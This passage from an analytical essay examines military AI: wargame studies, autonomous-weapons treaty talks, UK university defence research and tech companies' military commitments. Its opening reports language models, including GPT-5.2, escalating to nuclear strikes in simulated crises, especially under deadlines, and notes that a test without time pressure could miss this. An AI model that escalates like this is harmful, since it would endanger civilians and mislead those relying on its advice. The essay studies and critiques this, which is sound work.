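| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models, but when it faced defeat by a fixed turn, it escalated sharply and won most of its games. A safety test without time pressure could therefore have missed its most dangerous behaviour.

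The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule made its choices more severe. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". This illustrates how an error can turn a limited attack into a general war, but it is not evidence of how often real systems fail, because Payne had written the probability of error into the game.

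The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Both sides lost forces, but civilian deaths did not count towards the result. Conceding usually meant losing ground, so the models' refusal to concede is weak evidence of what they would advise a government whose cities were at risk. In some scenarios, a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. Newer models have since replaced all three.

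Real command systems differ in more basic ways, since a president has advisers, allies and several sources of warning, and can telephone the other side. Payne's models had no radar data to interpret and no malware to detect, so the games do not test Simms and Parkinson's main argument. The games are more relevant to an adviser who asks a language model how to respond to a threat. In an earlier study, which Payne cites, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Armed forces have good reason to test such advice under time pressure before they use it.

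### The race between states

Inglesant (2025), in *Responsible AI*, described competition over AI as an arms race between the United States and China. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that surpasses people in all cognitive tasks. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a company that planned to invest $500 billion in AI. Weeks later, just after the Chinese model DeepSeek had shaken American confidence, France announced €109 billion of private investment.

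Inglesant recalled that scientists on the original Manhattan Project had worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, until calculations showed this to be highly unlikely or impossible. He contrasted this with Geoffrey Hinton's warning that loss of control over AI is a much more probable danger. Inglesant concluded that any hope of slowing the race must come from international cooperation.

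Most of the money he listed was for civilian AI, so it is indirect evidence of a military race. His evidence of cooperation was also weak. More than 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. But the statement was not binding, so China could sign it without slowing down.

The main objection to restraint is that a state that holds back may lose to one that does not. In a standard game theory model of this problem, two states each decide whether to build a weapon. The first number in each cell is the outcome for state A and the second is the outcome for state B, with higher numbers being better.

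| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one more point by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 2 points each, although both would have preferred that neither build, which would have given them 3 each.

A treaty can change this if states can detect cheating. Suppose a state that catches the other cheating starts building too. The cheating state then gets 4 if it isn't caught and 2 if it is, compared with 3 for keeping the treaty, so a state does better by cheating if the chance of being caught is below one half.

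Limits on autonomous weapons may be hard to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look the same as one that does not, and new software can turn one into the other. Inspectors could ask for records of who approved each attack, but a state could withhold or forge them. Limits on the most advanced civilian AI might be easier to check, because training it requires large data centres. Inglesant's call for cooperation may therefore be more practical for advanced AI in general than for autonomous weapons.

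Some bans have worked without strong inspections, especially when the weapon offered little advantage. States prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the letter from AI researchers that Simms and Parkinson quoted cited this ban as a model. Autonomous drones, however, are much more useful in war than blinding lasers. The landmine treaty is a less encouraging precedent. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave it in 2025 because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

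### SGR's demand and the Geneva talks

Simms and Parkinson called for a ban on developing and deploying autonomous weapons. They wanted the British government to support it through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that already bans blinding lasers. They did not define the weapons or make exceptions. Taken literally, their ban could cover missile-defence systems that fire without approval, though even Suchman was willing to accept those systems.

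In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair developed a draft. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

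The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

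The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text became weaker. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
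| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", partly to codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The final agreement gives states until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus and leaves open whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). ABC News reported that Stop Killer Robots called the agreement a "watered-down mandate". The ministry has a point, because states may now draft a text rather than only discuss its elements, but Russia and the United States can still veto whatever they draft.

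In 2018, SGR demanded that the UK Government, which opposed a ban, support one. Even if the government had agreed, Russia's objection would still have stood.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, an option that some observers and former military officials raised with Reuters. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. SGR is familiar with this approach from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated at the UN General Assembly without the nuclear powers. Such a treaty could have stricter rules because opponents could not veto them. It would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, but it could discourage suppliers and banks in other countries and put pressure on governments to explain their use of these weapons.

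### Responsible use under rules

Supporters of "responsible use" want armed forces to adopt AI under rules that limit its risks. The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, set up on a Dutch initiative, made this case in *Responsible by Design* (2025), which argues for building legal and ethical requirements into military AI from its design onwards. An American-led political declaration of 2023 similarly calls on states to test military AI, train its users, review its legality and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

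This approach has a practical advantage over SGR's ban because it can also cover AI targeting systems such as Lavender and Maven, and the warning software behind the nuclear fears described in the briefing. Armed forces also have their own reasons to test their systems, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition and may hit their own troops.

The 2023 declaration is weak on enforcement because it is not binding and has no inspectors. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, but not Russia or China. An army whose government has endorsed it can still decide for itself how much testing is enough, and outsiders may learn of a failure only after people have died.

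States could combine a ban with responsible use. Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that attack people, and restricting where, when and against which targets armed forces may use the rest. These rules would allow missile defence but prohibit the robots that Sharkey feared would shoot a child. States would still need separate rules for AI targeting systems, and nuclear-armed states would have to address launch on warning in their own talks.

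## Universities, arms companies and technology firms

SGR wants limits on the people who build the technology, in addition to treaties and military rules, which apply to governments. SGR's *Who controls science and technology?* singles out the military and private corporations as powerful interests in science. It argues that armed forces and arms companies pay for the research they want, and that academics who need grants adapt to this. Universities have few rules on military work, so each researcher has to decide alone whether to take the money and has little say over what the funder later does with the results.

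### Military money and the direction of research

In *Militarising research* (2022), Parkinson criticised the science and technology strategy that the Ministry of Defence published in October 2020. The ministry listed seven "technology families" that it wanted to exploit, including AI, autonomous systems, sensors, advanced materials and energy storage. Parkinson concluded that the ministry intended to bring most of British science under its influence. The list is weak evidence of that intention, because the ministry could want better batteries without wanting to control battery research.

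The British government promised at least £6.6 billion for military research and development over four years. That is £1.65 billion a year, or 7.5% of the £22 billion a year it then planned to spend on all public research by 2024–25. Much military research takes place in companies and government laboratories. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2023) estimated that universities receive hundreds of millions of pounds a year in military funding, but called the figures "very uncertain". British universities receive roughly £7 billion a year in research grants and contracts, so the military share is probably several per cent. That is too little to set the direction of university research as a whole, but it could determine what a robotics laboratory works on.

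In *Disciplining dissent*, Shewan (2025) adds that universities short of money are more receptive to arms companies, which offer grants, placements and jobs for graduates. She shows that universities are cutting costs and that arms companies are recruiting on campus, but gives no example of a department that changed its research as a result.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, is a better example of steering. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told it to put defence and national security at the centre of its work and suggested that its long-term funding could depend on reform. The chief executive announced her resignation two months later. Kyle was the minister for civilian science, so his intervention fits Parkinson's claim that military priorities were spreading beyond the Ministry of Defence.

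### The investigation of 13 institutions

SGR's best-known evidence on universities comes from the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues looked for research that could contribute to autonomous weapons and reported their findings in *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (2022). Student fellows searched the internet between July 2021 and March 2022, interviewed some researchers and sent freedom of information requests. The investigators then graded each project.

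| Rating | Criteria | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Aims at weaponry, targeting or tactics such as swarming; could increase automation in weapons; has money from a defence ministry agency or a contractor with a record in military autonomy | Better sensors, paid for by a defence contractor |
| Medium | Dual-use research in robotics, computing, sensors or a similar field that could contribute if nobody controls its use | Software for self-driving vehicles |
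| Lower | No immediately apparent military or dual-use application | A regulatory framework for autonomous technology |
| Insufficient information | Too little published to judge | A project with a one-sentence description |

They found 65 projects "at risk" of contributing, directly or indirectly, to autonomous weapons. They rated 17 as higher risk and the other 48 as medium risk, lower risk or impossible to grade.

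One of the higher-risk projects was "Flexible autonomy for swarm robotics", at the Turing Institute and the University of Southampton. It developed software to help people supervise large groups of robots, and its researchers hoped that up to 100 robots could operate with minimal human oversight. Its stated use was disaster response. The French defence company Thales was a partner and supplied the only examples of possible uses, which involved drones.

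A project apparently must meet all three criteria to be rated higher-risk. The first is easy to meet, because swarming counts as a military tactic even when the robots are looking for earthquake survivors. The second is plausibly met, since software that lets one person supervise more rescue drones could do the same for armed drones. The third is uncertain, because Griffiths and colleagues listed Thales as a partner but recorded the funding as "unknown". A project at Cranfield University fits the rating much better. The European Defence Agency paid €434,000 for research on how drones in a swarm could divide tasks among themselves.

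As far as the investigators knew, neither project became a weapon. For that to happen, a company would have to obtain the software, adapt it to an armed drone, add target recognition and let the drone attack without approval. "At risk" means only that such a path is conceivable. Griffiths and colleagues did not trace any of the 65 projects along it, and they wrote that they were not inferring that all of the projects contributed to autonomous weapons at the time.

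Edwards (2023) summarised the results for SGR but went beyond them, writing that the 17 projects were meant to contribute directly to weaponry or to military capabilities such as targeting and swarming. That description does not match the stated purpose of the Turing project. Edwards had also contributed to the investigation, so her article does not independently confirm it.

The choice of institutions also limits the findings. Griffiths and colleagues picked 13 that had relevant technical expertise and known links to the Ministry of Defence and arms companies, so each was likely to have done some relevant research. The average of five projects per institution cannot be applied to Britain's more than 100 other universities. The investigators also did not report how many projects they had examined, so the 65 relevant ones could be a large or a tiny share of the research even at these 13. They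 believed they had missed many relevant projects, partly because universities published so little.

Several universities rejected the accusation. Southampton said it had always refused to design or develop weapons, and Cambridge protested "in the strongest terms". These denials are compatible with the investigation's findings, because a university that avoids weapons work can still produce software useful to a weapons maker.

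### Oxford and Edinburgh

Two other SGR articles give figures for individual universities. Manthorpe Rizatepe (2021) reported that Oxford had received well over £100 million in a decade from the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and from companies "with a prominent arms-focus". Her list includes Rolls-Royce and Airbus, which do much of their business in civil aviation, so the total overstates military funding. The £129,000 that Rolls-Royce paid Oxford's engineering department for work on Tempest, a planned combat aircraft, is more informative, though it is unclear from this figure whether the work had anything to do with autonomy.

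In *Is the University of Edinburgh involved in research for autonomous weapons?*, Andrés Sánchez (2022) described two larger projects. The first, worth nearly £4.1 million over six years, was about signal processing, which includes methods for detecting, recognising and tracking targets. The research had an obvious military use, and the Ministry of Defence helped to fund the wider programme. BAE Systems, Leonardo and Thales were partners.

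The second project received £2.6 million to study the governance and regulation of autonomous systems. BAE Systems and Thales were also partners in this project, and Andrés Sánchez worried that commercial pressure would favour lax rules. Her concern about influence is reasonable, but it has little to do with building weapons. The investigation she co-wrote even used a project on regulation as its example of lower risk.

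### Who carries the ethical burden

The investigation's firmest findings are that none of the 13 institutions mentioned autonomous weapons or military research in its research ethics policy, and that none fully answered a freedom of information request from the investigators. Anyone can check these findings without guessing what a project might lead to.

There is less evidence about the researchers themselves. A Cambridge roboticist told the investigators that they did not actively support autonomous weapons but would consider working with organisations linked to such weapons if this kept their research funded. Researchers at University College London (UCL) said they did not understand the issue well. Edwards wrote that researchers "often" have to choose between their ethics and their projects. That may be true, but Griffiths and colleagues described only a handful of interviews and did not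 report how many they held.

In 2022, Parkinson called for more scientists to refuse military-funded work. This leaves the burden on individuals, whom Edwards wanted to relieve of it. A professor with several grants can turn one down, but a doctoral student may depend on a single sponsor, and the investigators found at least six doctoral training centres with defence partners. Edwards's proposals are fairer to such students. She wanted universities to publish their funding, assess dual-use projects and sign a pledge by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, against lethal autonomous weapons.

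Edinburgh rejected the pledge in 2021 because much of its research was dual-use. UCL signed, but the investigators still found at least two projects there with defence partners and possible relevance to autonomous weapons. This suggests that Edinburgh could have signed with little effect on its research, and that the pledge alone changes little.

Manthorpe Rizatepe suggested that universities could require funders to guarantee that they will not use the research in autonomous weapons. In the swarm project, Thales could have given such a guarantee for the code and technical help it received, but this would not have bound other companies that read the published papers. The university would also need a way to check compliance and a definition of an autonomous weapon, which the British government declines to give.

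She also pointed to about 20 German universities that had adopted "civil clauses" promising to do only civilian research. The clauses have since met political resistance, and Bavaria prohibited them in 2024.

### The case for defence research

Defenders of military research say that universities have a duty to help protect the society that pays for them. In Times Higher Education's *Defence work a ‘fundamental responsibility’ of universities*, this argument rests partly on the threat from Russia. *The Wartime University* (2025), from the higher education think tank HEPI, gives the examples of Birmingham physicists who developed the cavity magnetron, which greatly improved radar, and Cambridge mathematicians who helped to break the Enigma code. A strict civil clause would have barred both groups from helping the war effort against Nazi Germany.

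Parkinson argued that military research takes money and expertise away from work on poverty, climate change and other causes of insecurity. This is a good reason to question the size of the military budget, but a weaker reason for every scientist to refuse military work, because a country under attack needs air defence sooner than it needs research on international development. He did not say whether he would accept any such work.

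The wartime examples do not justify secrecy or a lack of ethics rules in peacetime. A university could accept work on radar and missile defence, refuse work on weapons that choose human targets, and publish the names of its funders.

The second difficulty is that a university cannot tell in advance who will use its results. Edinburgh's College of Science and Engineering told the investigators that most of its research either had benign uses or was not tied to any particular use. A ban on all research with a possible military use would exclude most of robotics and computer vision. Rules are more practical when they depend on the funder, the intended use and what the funder receives, all of which a university knows when it signs a contract.

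Academic freedom is an argument against a complete ban on work with arms companies, since a ban would stop willing researchers from doing lawful work, but it is not an argument against disclosure. Academic freedom also protects critics of these companies. Shewan reports that Glasgow, Loughborough and Heriot-Watt universities agreed to monitor student societies' social media for signs of protest against arms companies at careers fairs. A university that defends its researchers' freedom to work with these companies should also defend its students' freedom to object.

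### Promises by technology companies

Inglesant argued in February 2025 that technology companies were giving up their principles. His main example was OpenAI, which loosened its rules on military use in early 2024 and announced in October that it would work on national security. In December it partnered with the weapons company Anduril to develop defences against drones.

These claims are accurate but incomplete. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. The Anduril project was for shooting down or disabling drones, a use of automation that even some critics of autonomous weapons accept. OpenAI later won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified networks. It said its models would not direct autonomous weapons. But the contract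 wording it published applied this limit only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve every attack.

Inglesant missed the clearest broken promise, which was Google's. After employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both commitments on 4 February 2025, nine days before his article appeared. By December 2025, Pentagon staff could use Google's Gemini model through a new military AI platform.

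| Company | Limit on military use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No military or warfare uses | Dropped in January 2024; narrower limits remain |
| Google | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Dropped in February 2025 |
| Microsoft | No mass surveillance of civilians | Enforced against an Israeli military unit in September 2025 |
| Anthropic | No autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance | Kept, at the cost of its Pentagon business |

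Inglesant also criticised Microsoft for selling cloud and AI services, including OpenAI's models, to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. Microsoft confirmed in May 2025 that it supplied Israel's defence ministry, but said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services in September, but its other contracts with the Israeli military continued.

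Three weeks later, Parkinson told SGR's conference that companies had "now discarded" earlier commitments to minimise military work. That fits Google and OpenAI but not Microsoft, which had openly sold technology to armed forces for decades and had just restricted a military customer.

He argued more broadly that a "polluter elite", who run fossil fuel and other high-carbon companies, and a "cyber elite", who run technology companies, share an interest in militarisation. Armed forces buy both oil and computing, so both groups profit when military budgets grow. Simms's April 2026 article repeats the argument in one paragraph on militarisation.

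Neither gave figures for these profits. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, so its Pentagon contract would have supplied only about 1.5% of that even if it had received the full $200 million that year. Arms companies and military AI specialists such as Anduril depend far more on military spending. Inglesant called military work both lucrative and politically astute. For the largest technology companies, the political goodwill may matter more than the profit.

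Parkinson and Simms both linked Amazon, Google and Microsoft to what they called genocide in Gaza. Parkinson relied on a UN report by Francesca Albanese, an independent expert who does not speak for the UN. Simms attributed a finding of genocide to the UN Human Rights Council, but the finding came from a commission of inquiry that the council set up. Israel rejects the accusation.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

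Some companies argue that they can do more good by setting conditions when they supply the military than by refusing to supply it. Inglesant doubted this and quoted MIT Technology Review's warning that companies with the US military as a customer "do not get to decide how their products are used". Anthropic has since tested this warning.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but prohibited their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use, and a $200 million contract collapsed. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

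The courts have disagreed about whether the designations were lawful. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation. Her ruling let the Pentagon choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic through unrelated business (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly restricted models could shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail.

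In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

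A company can therefore set limits, but a government may make them very expensive. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Microsoft risked much less because it was restricting a foreign customer with no comparable power over it.

Anthropic's limits were also narrower than SGR's demands. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a reason that could stop applying as the technology improves. Neither limit covered software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

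Such limits also face a democratic objection, because voters can remove a government but not the head of a company who decides what an army may do with the company's software. SGR has reason to take this seriously, since it worries about unaccountable corporate power. Its preferred solution, a law that binds every supplier and every armed force, would avoid the problem.

### Spending 20% on benefits and harms

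Simms and Parkinson's two demands in the 2018 briefing were a ban on autonomous weapons and that 20% of AI research and development budgets go to assessing the potential benefits and harms, including suggesting ways to prevent harm. The table applies the 20% share to the two Edinburgh projects and to a hypothetical company that spends £1 billion a year.

| Budget | Total | 20% | 20% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
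| Signal processing, 6 years | £4.1 million | £820,000 | About £137,000 |
| Governance of autonomous systems, 3.5 years | £2.6 million | £520,000 | About £149,000 |
| Invented company, 1 year | £1 billion | £200 million | £200 million |

In the signal processing project, £137,000 a year would pay for about one researcher, including overheads. This person could study how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, find out what the arms companies receive, and propose contract terms. If the total budget stayed the same, the project would have a fifth less money for technical work.

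Simms and Parkinson did not specify whether each project must spend 20% or whether a university could meet the target across all its research. The whole governance project is arguably an assessment of benefits and harms. If the two projects were counted together, its £2.6 million cost would be 39% of the £6.7 million total. Edinburgh could then meet the target without spending anything on assessing the signal processing project, which has the clearer military use.

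How much 20% comes to depends on what counts as research spending. If the company spends £700 million on computing and £300 million on everything else, 20% of the total is £200 million, but only £60 million if computing is excluded. The company might also count tests it would have run anyway. An arms manufacturer could describe trials of a drone's accuracy as an assessment of harm, although the same trials help it sell the drone.

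The briefing also does not specify who would do the assessments, whether they would be public, or whether a bad result could stop a project. These questions are hardest for military research, where secrecy may prevent outsiders from seeing the work. Simms and Parkinson acknowledged that they were in no position to make detailed recommendations for regulation, but they gave no reason for choosing 20%. The Human Genome Project in the United States, a well-known precedent, set aside only 3% to 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions.

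OpenAI voluntarily made a similar promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling highly capable AI. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. A public funder could enforce the rule more easily by making it a condition of its grants. British research councils could do this for projects like the two at Edinburgh, but not for research that companies fund themselves.
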